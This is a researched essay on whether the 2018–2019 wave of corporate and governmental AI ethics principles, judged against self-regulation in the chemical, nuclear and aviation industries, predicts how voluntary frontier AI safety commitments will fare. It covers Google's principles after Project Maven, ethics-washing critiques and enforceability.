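# The AI ethics principles of 2018–2019 as a forecast for voluntary frontier safety commitments

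## The AI ethics principles of 2016 to 2019

AI ethics principles are published statements of broad values, such as fairness or transparency, that an organisation says will guide its work on artificial intelligence. Most of the ones researchers have collected date from a few years around 2018, when technology companies, governments, professional bodies and campaign groups published dozens of them. Almost none had legal force. Since 2023 the developers of the most capable AI models have made a second set of promises, about testing their models, safeguarding them and holding them back if they prove too dangerous. The two sets differ in content, but both began as promises companies made without a law requiring them. The record of the older set is now long enough to examine for what it suggests about the newer one.

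### Promises and how to test them

A voluntary commitment is a public promise about conduct that the law did not require at the time. It is usually narrower than an ethics principle. For example, "we value safety" is a principle, while "we will let an outside laboratory test each model before release" is a commitment. Many documents contain both. A promise is enforceable when someone other than the promisor can establish a breach and impose consequences, such as a court, a professional body that can strike off a member, or a customer with a cancellation clause.

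Enforceability comes in degrees, so it helps to ask four separate things about any promise:

- **Is a breach recognisable?** A single sale breaks the promise "we will not sell face recognition to the police", but it is hard to say what would break "we will respect privacy".
- **Can outsiders see it?** A developer that promises to publish a test report on release day leaves a visible gap if it doesn't, whereas one that promises to test thoroughly in-house leaves no trace either way.
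- **Can someone else penalise it?** A customer can sue over a term in a contract and will struggle to sue over a sentence in a blog post.
- **Is the promise hard to withdraw?** Repealing a statute takes a vote in a legislature, and changing a web page takes an afternoon.

Withdrawal belongs on the list because a promise that its maker can delete shortly before breaking it never produces a breach at all.

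### How the lists multiplied

*An Updated Round Up of Ethical Principles of Robotics and AI* (Winfield, 2019) lists the known sets of principles by date. Three are from before 2017, the earliest being Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and eight are from 2017 alone. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the most ambitious of those eight, the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, in January 2017. They cover topics from research funding to superintelligence, and *Principles for AI* (Clarke, 2019) reprints them in full. Under principle 5, teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Under principle 21, "catastrophic or existential risks" call for planning and mitigation in proportion to their expected impact. The principles don't specify who should do the planning or who should check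 that it has been done.

Publication then sped up. Of the 200 documents that *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) gathered, 129 date from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018. Jessica Fjeld, who later led one of the early systematic comparisons, recalled feeling in early 2018 that she was "hearing about a new set of AI principles every other day" (*Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, Berkman Klein Center, 2020).

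Corrêa and colleagues suggest that a run of scandals may partly explain why so many principles appeared in these years. In 2016 reporters found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the risk-prediction program COMPAS was almost twice as likely to label Black people higher-risk as white people. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a person, and the press exposed Cambridge Analytica's use of personal data for political advertising without consent. Clarke argues instead that suppliers and users of AI worried about regulation and made a concerted effort "to calm the public's nerves". Critics would soon call this ethics washing, the use of ethical statements to look responsible or to delay regulation without changing conduct. The two explanations are compatible, because scandals make regulation more likely and publishing a list of principles is an easy response to both.

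Google's principles followed an employee protest over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which the company had developed AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and in May dozens resigned, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. AI Business (2018) put the signatures at over 3,000, and Digital Trends at more than 4,000. The signatories argued partly in commercial terms, writing that the project would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent". Google gave way at the start of June and said it would not renew the contract, and about a week later, on 7 June, Pichai published the company's AI principles, according to the Inquirer's *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*.

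Among other companies, IBM named five values in September 2018: accountability, value alignment, explainability, fairness and user data rights. It asked designers to align AI with the norms of their "user group", which leaves open what they owe to people outside it. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) counted 75 words in Microsoft's list and found it the most minimal of the sets he examined. OpenAI, which later became one of the main makers of frontier safety promises, published a Charter in 2018, in which Hagendorff found only four distinct ethical topics.

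In Europe the drafting was slower and more public. The European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI whose members included ethicists, lawyers, machine learning researchers and trade unionists. Stix (2021) recounts in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the group released a draft for public comment about half a year into the writing and published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019. From June the Commission had companies try out the accompanying assessment list, with 50 day-long interviews and two surveys. Stix cites critics who complained that industry had too much say and that the group had blurred its "red lines". Still, the process was more serious than publishing a blog post, and the Commission later drew on the guidelines' seven requirements when it drafted AI legislation.

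In May 2019 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted a Recommendation on AI, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence issued the Beijing AI Principles. Hagendorff notes that China's Ministry of Science and Technology backed the Beijing text. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, a review of Chinese academic writing, classes it as a private-sector document with government endorsement, distinct from the Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI, which the Chinese government produced itself. In June the G20 countries adopted principles drawn from the OECD's. Within about two months, the US, the EU and China had all endorsed principles that used much the same vocabulary.

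### Google's seven aims and four exclusions

Because so much of the later argument turns on wording, one list deserves a close reading, and Google's is the best candidate. Google described its seven aims as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". AI, it wrote, should:

1. "Be socially beneficial." Google will go ahead where it believes the likely benefits "substantially exceed" the foreseeable risks and downsides.
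2. "Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias." Google concedes here that telling fair biases from unfair ones "is not always simple" and varies between cultures.
3. "Be built and tested for safety." Tests in constrained environments will happen "in appropriate cases".
4. "Be accountable to people." This means "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal".
5. "Incorporate privacy design principles." People get an opportunity for notice and consent, and an "appropriate" degree of openness and control where data is concerned.
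6. "Uphold high standards of scientific excellence." Google undertakes to share knowledge through research, best practices and teaching materials.
7. "Be made available for uses that accord with these principles." Google will weigh a technology's main purpose, how unique it is, the scale of its effects and the company's own part in the project.

The grammar changes after that. Where the aims have "should" and "seek to", the next passage has a flat "we will not design or deploy AI", followed by four kinds of application:

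1. "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm." If there is a material risk of harm, Google will proceed "only where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks".
2. Weapons, along with any technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".
3. Systems that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms".
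4. Anything "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

After pledging not to develop AI for weapons, Google said it would continue working with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

### Agreement on words

As lists of AI principles multiplied, researchers began to count them. The most cited of these studies is Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019). They found 27 documents through four web pages that collected links to AI guidelines, 28 through Google searches and 17 by following up references. They found another 12 before they stopped searching on 23 April 2019, for a total of 84. One researcher tagged the relevant text by hand, and 1,180 of the 3,457 tags concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted those 1,180 into eleven values. Companies had written 19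 of the documents and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, and no African or South American country had issued its own.

Fjeld and her colleagues compared 36 documents and found eight themes. Hagendorff deliberately chose a smaller set, leaving out purely national documents and most corporate policies but keeping the company lists that the press had made famous. His preprint covers 21 guidelines, and the published version, Hagendorff (2020), covers 22. Corrêa and colleagues chose a larger set because they thought filtering by prominence distorts the picture of world opinion. They merged two public repositories, added web searches, and ended with 200 documents in five languages from 37 countries, which they sorted under 17 principles.

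The table shows the share of documents in which each earlier review found the most common values. The figures for Fjeld's study come from the summary by Corrêa and colleagues, and those for the published version of Hagendorff's review come from the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*.

| Value | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Fjeld and colleagues (36) | Hagendorff (22) |
|---|---|---|---|
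| Fairness, justice | 81% | 100% | 82% |
| Transparency | 87% | 94% | 73% |
| Accountability, responsibility | 71% | 97% | 77% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% | 82% |
| Safety, avoiding harm | 71% | 81% | 73% |

Some of the spread probably comes from how each team grouped its terms. Jobin and colleagues, for instance, counted diversity, redress and access to benefits under justice. Even so, three teams with different samples and methods found the same few terms, and Corrêa and colleagues found much the same top five in their larger set.

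The dangers at the centre of frontier developers' promises after 2023 were marginal in the earlier lists. Hagendorff reported that none of the guidelines he reviewed discussed existential threats from AI. That isn't quite right, since his sample included the Asilomar principles, which explicitly mention such risks, but the subject got little more than a line or two. Corrêa and colleagues classed only about 2% of their documents as mainly concerned with long-term risks, though about half mixed long-term worries with present ones.

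### Disagreement on meaning

The documents agreed more on which principles to name than on what those principles required. Jobin and colleagues found that they differed on how to interpret a principle, why it matters, whom and what it covers, and how to carry it out. Under transparency, for example, some issuers wanted developers to disclose source code, while others wanted disclosure of how they use data, of a system's limitations, or of who has invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profits tended to propose audits, while companies tended to propose technical fixes.

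The documents also disagreed about accountability. Jobin and colleagues found that it was "rarely defined" and that developers, designers, "institutions" and "industry" were variously named as the responsible party. In the larger sample of Corrêa and colleagues, most issuers had developers in mind, but some extended responsibility to users and even to algorithms. Corrêa and colleagues also repeat an example from Fjeld's study of two documents that both count as supporting privacy but treat consent differently. A Chinese white paper of 2018 allowed that AI might gather information beyond what people had consented to, whereas an Indian discussion paper called for a mass effort to make people aware enough to consent properly.

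Few of the lists seem to have named any means of enforcement, though the available figures measure this only indirectly. Corrêa and colleagues classed 98% of their 200 documents as soft law, meaning guidance without legal obligation, and found that 4.5%, or nine documents, proposed binding rules (a few did both). All nine seem to have come from governments, since the share among government documents was 18.7%, which also works out to nine. Only 2% of the 200 documents supplied practical tools, such as a self-assessment survey or code for reducing bias.

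Companies cannot pass laws, but they can submit to outside audits, promise certification, or protect employees who report a breach. Of the 21 guidelines in the table of Hagendorff's preprint, 12 discuss human oversight, control or auditing, four discuss certification of AI products, and two discuss protection for whistleblowers. The oversight category is broad, and includes people monitoring a machine as well as outsiders monitoring a company. Jobin and colleagues concluded that it remained unclear who should enforce ethical oversight. Clarke, who compiled 22 sets of principles, wrote that they "impose no actual obligations on any organisation".

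### One word and two lending policies

The trouble with meaning is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a hundred people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for loans, and a lender's model sorts them into three bands. In the top band 90% of people would repay, in the middle band 60%, and in the bottom band 20%. These rates are the same for both groups, so the score means the same thing for both.

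| | Top band | Middle band | Bottom band | Total who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 people, 72 would repay | 10 people, 6 would repay | 10 people, 2 would repay | 80 |
| Group B | 40 people, 36 would repay | 30 people, 18 would repay | 30 people, 6 would repay | 60 |

One lender approves only applicants in the top score band. It rejects 8 of the 80 people in group A who would have repaid (10%) and 24 of the 60 in group B (40%), so a reliable borrower from group B is four times as likely to be rejected as one from group A. The lender still calls its policy fair, with some justification, because it ignores group membership, treats people with the same score alike, and has a 10% default rate among borrowers in each group.

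A second lender considers that 40% unacceptable, so it also approves the middle band, but only in group B. It now turns away 6 of the 60 reliable borrowers in group B, or 10%, the same rate as in group A. This lender also calls its policy fair, because someone who would repay has the same chance of a loan in either group. But it refuses loans to ten people in group A's middle band, six of whom would have repaid, while lending to thirty people in group B with the same scores. And 16 of group B's 70 borrowers default, or 23%, compared with 10% in group A.

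Even a cleverer lender could not satisfy both ideas at once here. If it approves the top two bands for everyone, it wrongly refuses 2 of 80 in group A (2.5%) and 6 of 60 in group B (10%). With the same cut-off for both groups, the error rates match only if the lender approves everybody or nobody.

Which policy is better depends on why the groups differ, what the law allows and what a lender owes to people it has never met, and reasonable people disagree about all three. Both lenders could publish Google's second aim word for word, and each could accuse the other of breaching it. The definitions of fairness in the other lists would not settle the dispute. Corrêa and colleagues quote one document in which fairness means that AI provides socio-economic opportunities for all, and another in which it means that AI systems do not unjustly harm. The second lender could cite the first definition,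 and either lender could cite the other, because it doesn't say which harms are unjust. The finding about COMPAS concerned a real gap of this kind, in error rates between two groups.

### Google's list against the four tests

Breaches of Google's seven aims are hard to recognise. The lending example shows why for one aim, and the others have loopholes of their own. "Appropriate" or "appropriately" occurs five times in the text under aims three to five, and each time Google judges what is appropriate. It would also be very hard to prove that a company had not sought to develop its systems in accordance with best practices.

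The exclusions are better, though some are clearer than others. The ban on technologies that cause "overall harm" is weak, because Google may go ahead whenever it believes that the benefits outweigh the harm. The surveillance exclusion depends on "internationally accepted norms" that Google does not list. The exclusion based on international law and human rights at least refers to texts that Google did not write, so an outsider can argue from treaties and court rulings. The weapons exclusion is the clearest of the four, since building a guided missile would obviously breach it.

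Even Google's commitment on weapons is unclear in borderline cases such as Project Maven. Software that picks out objects in drone footage does not itself injure anyone, but AI Business described the purpose of the work as improving the targeting of drone strikes. It is debatable whether such software would "directly facilitate" injury, and whether that would be its "principal purpose". Google had already decided to let the contract lapse, so it never had to answer these questions in public.

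Breaches of aims and of exclusions are equally hard for outsiders to see. In the 2018 post, Google did not commit to publishing its reviews of individual projects, listing the contracts it turned down or allowing an outside audit. It did promise "internal and external engagement", but that phrase is too vague to require any specific disclosure. Outsiders would have had to rely on journalists and people inside the company to learn whether Google had kept its word on surveillance.

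Employees were also the only people in a position to penalise Google. The post gives no role to a regulator, a court or a standards body, but employees could resign, and the Maven letter shows they understood that threatening the company's reputation among recruits gave them leverage. Clarke thought that any influence such documents had would come from "the hovering threat of deep public disquiet", and for Google in 2018 that seems about right, if the public includes the staff. It is hard to credit the principles themselves, however, because the staff won their concession before the list appeared. The petition came in April, the resignations in May and the decision on the contract at the start of June. It was still unclear whether Google would keep to the written principles once the anger had faded and a rival was willing to take the work.

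Nothing in the text bound Google to keep the principles. Google had announced them in a blog post and could revise them in another. Google said in 2018 that it had "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". Google's *AI Principles*, a later edition of the same document, ends its list of four exclusions with a warning that "this list may evolve". In February 2025 Google rewrote its principles and dropped the pledges on weapons and surveillance.

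## Why critics said the principles could not bind, 2018 to 2020

Between 2018 and 2020, academics in philosophy, law and computing argued that the new AI principles would do little to change what companies built. They criticized the vague wording, but also asked who employs AI developers, who can punish them, and what a company gains by signing a list. Research on older industries, some of it published decades earlier, provides evidence on the same questions.

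### The comparison with medicine

Much of medical ethics is based on four principles: respect for the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The European Commission's expert group proposed four similar principles for AI: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that this resemblance gave lists of AI principles undeserved credibility. He thought principles guide doctors because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

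One difference Mittelstadt sees between medicine and AI development is that medicine has a common aim. Doctors and patients may disagree about what health is, but both want the patient to have it, and law and professional codes give doctors a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI development has no equivalent of the patient. A company that builds software to score defendants or insurance applicants owes its duties to its shareholders, and the people being scored are usually not its customers. Mittelstadt concludes that ethical decisions in AI become a competition between interests, whereas in medicine they are closer to a joint effort.

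He anticipates the objection that hospitals have budgets too, and that private companies develop many new treatments. He answers that strict regulation stops them from putting profit before patients, whereas AI companies face only partial limits, such as data protection law. This is a large concession, because if regulation is what protects patients in a private hospital, the shared aim may matter less than the law.

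Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847, and the current one gives detailed opinions on particular practices and technologies. Many revisions to medical standards followed disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 was a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the US National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report of 1978 were responses to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated to observe it. By contrast, AI developers come from many disciplines, work in large teams, and may never find out whom their system harmed, so the field had no agreed idea of negligence by which to judge them. Drafters who wanted broad support settled for words such as "fairness" and "dignity", which people can endorse while meaning incompatible things by them, as the two lenders did.

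Medicine also has established methods for turning principles into practice. Doctors seldom reason from the four principles when treating patients. They follow hospital policies and precedents, and ethics committees and professional boards settle the hard cases. To apply "fairness" to software, someone has to choose a more specific norm, such as equal error rates between groups, and then a technical requirement that satisfies it. Mittelstadt points out that each step is a new moral decision, and that agreement on the word "fairness" doesn't justify it. Researchers had developed methods for building values into design, but had tried them mostly in universities. These methods take time and money, and a company can abandon them when a deadline approaches.

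The last difference is professional accountability, meaning duties and sanctions that apply to a practitioner personally. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, and the patient can sue for malpractice. In most countries a software engineer needs no licence. The harshest penalty available to the field's two largest professional associations, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE, is expulsion, which does not stop a member from working. Mittelstadt therefore argues that a developer gives up nothing by signing a code and immediately improves its reputation.

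Of the four, accountability seems to matter most, because without it nobody has to try to apply the principles, whereas the lack of the other three makes them hard to apply. Accountability still does not guarantee ethical conduct. The Tuskegee study ran for forty years in a profession that already had codes, licences and malpractice law, and Mittelstadt acknowledges that medical standards have not prevented negligence altogether.

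He therefore proposed binding and visible accountability structures, independent ethical audits, and researcher access to commercial projects, so that the field could build precedents from real cases. He suggested licensing AI developers, starting with those who build high-risk or public-sector systems, such as face recognition for the police. He also wanted AI ethics to shift its focus from individuals to organisations, because professional codes direct attention to unethical people and away from unethical business models.

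The last two proposals are in tension, since a licence attaches to an individual, but they can still work together. An engineer who might lose a licence has a strong reason to refuse some instructions, and a company whose engineers all have that reason will struggle to get those instructions carried out. But Mittelstadt thought stronger accountability was unlikely in the near term. Proposals to license computing professionals were already decades old, and few places had adopted them.

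### An experiment with a code of ethics

A code without sanctions might still work by persuasion. The ACM, which revised its code in 2018 for the first time since 1992, describes it as a basis for ethical decision-making. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

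Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code, and gave them a short version and a link to the full text. Everyone then read eleven short dilemmas and for each one chose between two actions or answered "unsure". Seven of the dilemmas came from questions that programmers had posted on an online forum, and four from an earlier study of business students. One dilemma offered the chance to take company code home, much as an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo had done before he left for Uber. Another involved software that evades a test, as Volkswagen's did with diesel emissions.

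The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any vignette. Excluding two students who had barely looked at the material did not change the result.

However, a study of this size can only detect a large effect. It compared 49 professionals who saw the code with 56 who didn't. If half of the control group chose a certain answer, the code would have to raise that share to about 76% for an 80% chance of a significant result on that vignette, and correcting for eleven tests would require a still larger effect. If the code changed one developer's mind in ten, the study would probably have missed it. The largest gap in the counts was on a question about intellectual property, where 35 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (71%) chose the first option, compared with 28 of the other 56 (50%). With eleven vignettes and two sets of participants,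 one gap like that can easily arise by chance, and the students showed nothing similar. In an NC State announcement (2018), Emerson Murphy-Hill made the suitably narrow claim that the team was "unable to find any effect".

The design limits the conclusion in other ways. The control group had heard that their employer valued ethics, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general exhortation, not with the absence of any message. It also recorded what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do at work. Because ignoring the code had no consequences, the experiment is a reasonable test of principles like those of 2018 but a poor test of codes that an employer enforces.

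Evidence from other fields suggests that it matters whether a code of ethics is put into practice. McNamara and colleagues list six studies that found fewer unethical decisions where a code existed, and two that found no effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, that found no detectable effect on unethical behaviour from merely having a code. It did find an effect where organisations had built the code into their culture and actively enforced it.

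The answers to the Volkswagen vignette are the most troubling. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics, 21 chose to write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards would write it, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers suggest that stories about real consequences may influence developers more than a code of ethics does. This is plausible, though students who follow such news may differ from their classmates in other ways.

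### Three versions of the ethics-washing charge

Mittelstadt's argument does not depend on anyone's motives, but other critics thought weak principles served the companies' interests. The legal scholar Chris Marsden used the term "ethics washing" at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018, and critics soon applied it to several complaints.

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, objected to the use of ethics as a substitute for law. He argued that policymakers agreed they had to do something about technology but not on what, and that ethics offered them an easy alternative. He described a conference at which a member of the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had by then received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. She blamed the British government for this.

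Wagner's main example is the European Commission's plan to base its AI ethics guidelines on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, so he asks why the Commission didn't call for applying it to digital technology. Turning rights into ethical guidance produces what he calls "potential fundamental rights", which nobody can claim in court. The Commission had hinted that it might regulate more strictly but hadn't said when. Wagner observes that companies would probably have to violate these potential rights often and publicly before the Commission made them enforceable.

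Wagner did not want to abandon ethics. He proposed six minimum criteria for a serious ethical framework:

- people whom the technology affects take part early and regularly;
- an independent outside body has oversight;
- the procedures for making decisions are transparent;
- the list of standards is stable, with reasons for including some values and leaving out others;
- the framework does not replace fundamental or human rights;
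- it explains how its commitments relate to existing law, including what happens when the two conflict.

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher on the Commission's expert group, criticised the drafting in *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He wrote that he and a colleague had spent months working out "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Members from industry wanted the phrase removed, and the final text used "critical concerns" instead. The change made a breach much harder to recognise, because companies were now expected to think about such systems rather than refrain from building them.

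Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, argued in *The Intercept* in December 2019 that technology companies had helped fund much of the academic work on "ethical AI". He said the resulting field favoured voluntary principles and technical adjustments over legal bans.

These complaints call for different evidence. Wagner's complaint is about effects, so it can be true even if everyone involved is sincere. Mittelstadt agreed that declarations of principle give policymakers a reason not to legislate. But proving this would require showing that a law would otherwise have passed, and in Europe the guidelines later contributed to legislation. Metzinger gave a first-hand account of a specific edit, which readers could partly check by comparing drafts. Ochigame's charge is the hardest to prove, because funding can influence which questions researchers ask without dictating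 their answers. Mittelstadt disclosed that DeepMind money had once paid for his conference travel, and he still concluded that voluntary principles were inadequate.

### What could be said for the principles

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepted that ethics washing was increasing but thought the backlash had gone too far. She argued that critics had begun to equate ethics with company ethics boards and self-governance schemes, which trivialised moral philosophy. She has a point, since explaining why a legal practice is wrong takes a moral argument. But she was defending ethics as a subject rather than the published lists of principles.

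Other defences of the principles were more practical. Mittelstadt grants that principles can focus public debate and make developers more aware of ethical problems. One modest benefit is that a legislator who asks a company about explainability can expect it to recognise the term.

Another defence is that principles prepare the way for law. The history of medical research gives this mixed support. In the United States, Congress first passed the National Research Act, and the commission it created then wrote the principles of the Belmont Report. Those principles mattered because Congress had already decided to act. Where legislators have not made that decision, it may take a long time for law to follow the principles.

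The most persuasive defence of the principles is that a code gives staff a reason to decline unethical tasks, as earlier work cited by McNamara and colleagues suggests. An employee who refuses an assignment can cite the company's own published principle and claim to be upholding its policy, rather than defying the employer out of personal conviction. Mittelstadt also found some hope in the protests at Google. But he noted that people who put the public before their company often suffer serious personal consequences, and he thought it unacceptable for users to depend on developers' consciences or on a company's fear of embarrassment.

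### The chemical industry's code

Other industries had already tried to regulate themselves, and the American chemical industry is among the best-studied cases. Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries that citizens and governments distrust or consider inherently unsafe. The chemical industry was one of these. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s.

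The industry responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox asked whether it worked. The programme was far more detailed than the AI principles, with ten guiding principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. But the codes prescribed procedures rather than results. For example, a company had to run a programme for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and decided for itself how large the reduction should be.

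Enforcement was weak. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the results, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to verify them. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but by the time of the study it had not expelled any for doing so.

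Scholars disagreed about whether that should matter. Some thought that members would shame laggards at meetings, absorb new norms and learn better techniques from each other. Others predicted opportunism. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three obstacles. Bad performers may join to deflect scrutiny (adverse selection), members may stop trying once they have joined (moral hazard), and companies may benefit from the industry's improved reputation without contributing to it (free riding).

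Free riding is hard to stop when companies share a reputation. Suppose ten companies do, and cleaning up costs each one $6 million but improves the industry's standing by an amount worth $10 million, which all ten share equally. A company that cleans up alone gets back only $1 million. If all ten clean up, each gets $10 million in benefits and comes out $4 million ahead. But a company that signs up and does nothing while the other nine clean up gains $9 million, which is $5 million more than if it had cleaned up too. To deter this, the expected loss from shirking has to exceed $5 million. If outsiders catch only half of all shirkers, the penalty has to exceed $10 million.

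More generally, let *c* be the cost of complying, *b* the benefit to the whole industry, *n* the number of companies, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty. A company has a financial reason to comply when

*p* × *F* > *c* − *b*/*n*

With two companies instead of ten, the right-hand side falls from $5 million to $1 million. A very prominent company that captured $7 million of the benefit would clean up even without a penalty. King and Lenox expected large, well-known companies such as DuPont to join for a similar reason.

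To see what happened in practice, they used the Toxic Release Inventory, a database of emissions that American manufacturers must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each facility's actual emissions with an estimate of what a facility of its size and type would emit.

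Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join, but so were companies that polluted more than others in their sector. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the statistical models they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they advise caution about claiming that the programme made things worse. They are more confident that it didn't make members improve faster than non-members.

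The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but that overall trend does not show that Responsible Care succeeded. Most of the acceleration after 1990 came from companies outside the programme, while members kept cutting emissions at roughly their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly by turning public attention towards non-members.

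The study may have made members look dirtier than they were if they reported emissions more carefully than non-members, and toxic releases are only one of the things the codes cover. Still, *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already found collective-action problems in Responsible Care and called for a different approach to regulating the industry. According to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry defended Responsible Care by pointing out that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification. Responsible Care had originally lacked this kind of outside check.

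### Nuclear power, aviation and the regulator in the background

The nuclear industry's experience was more encouraging. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to set standards and assess each other's plants. According to King and Lenox, Joseph Rees studied the institute in detail and concluded that it greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

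Compared with Responsible Care, INPO had far fewer members, and regulation limited economic competition between them. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice chose to show its assessment of a plant to the commission, which then conducted its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Members therefore knew that a bad assessment could lead to regulatory action as well as embarrassment.

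INPO had all these advantages at once, so it is hard to say which made the difference. King and Lenox suspect it was enforcement. They propose that self-regulation needs explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", meaning people independent enough to be impartial and informed enough to judge an individual company. A state regulator or an independent certifier would qualify, and the press and campaign groups might too if they can obtain performance data. King and Lenox add that their own study would have been almost impossible in many other industries, which have no comparable public record of emissions.

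Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised to police their own compliance. Facilities kept the promise more often when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, but also when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions, possibly because a direct threat draws in companies that only want to escape punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were the least likely to follow through, so self-regulation worked worst where the public most needed it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can support conventional enforcement but cannot replace it.

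Aviation fits this pattern. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system in the United States for pilots and other staff to report their mistakes. The aviation regulator will generally waive penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. Reporting is voluntary, but it appeals to staff partly because the regulator has the power to suspend a licence. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) judge that industry consortia were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and draw on them for advice to AI companies. These examples are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about voluntary schemes that stand alone, because both industries operate under powerful safety regulators.

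These cases suggest that a voluntary code works when it requires results that outsiders can measure, someone independent checks them, and a body with legal power can step in. It also helps if the members are few, competition between them is limited, one member's failure damages all of them, and bad performers cannot join just to deflect criticism. The AI principles of 2018 and 2019 met hardly any of these conditions. Companies did share a reputation to some extent, but hundreds of them could publish principles, they competed fiercely, and no regulator was prepared to inspect their work.

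### What a critic in 2020 would have predicted

In 2020 nobody knew what the next set of promises would contain. But a critic who had read this literature could have made some fairly specific predictions about it:

1. Careless companies will sign as readily as careful ones, because signing costs little and offers cover.
2. The promises will mostly describe procedures, such as running tests or having a policy. Companies will decide for themselves what result is good enough.
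3. Companies will grade their own compliance. When one falls short, the others will not expel it or impose any other formal penalty.
4. When a promise stands in the way of a valuable contract or product, the company will reinterpret it, weaken it or withdraw it.
5. Companies and sympathetic politicians will cite the promises as a reason to delay binding law.
6. Compliance will be best where outsiders can measure it and a regulator, court or large customer can punish a breach.

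Evidence could contradict any of these. A company that gave up significant revenue to keep a promise, with no law or customer forcing it to, would count against the fourth. If companies kept promises about hidden internal work as reliably as promises to publish documents, that would cast doubt on the sixth.

The nuclear case also gave critics a reason to be less certain. If the next promises came from a handful of companies, each afraid that a rival's accident would lead to regulation of them all, the incentive to cheat would be weaker than it was among hundreds of chemical manufacturers. But regulation had shielded nuclear utilities from much of the pressure to compete with one another. AI companies had no such protection, and each would have to consider what it would lose by holding back while the others went ahead.

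## What companies did with their principles, 2018 to 2025

After publishing their principles, the largest technology companies set up committees to apply them, and some committees turned away paying customers. The companies soon abandoned other promises. The written principles, pressure from staff or the public, and commercial interest could each explain what happened. Their effects are hard to separate, partly because most of the evidence comes from the companies or from people who fell out with them.

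### Deals that committees refused

The best evidence that principles changed decisions comes from a September 2021 Reuters report, reprinted in Claims Journal (2021). Reuters interviewed the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM about products and deals their review panels had stopped or restricted.

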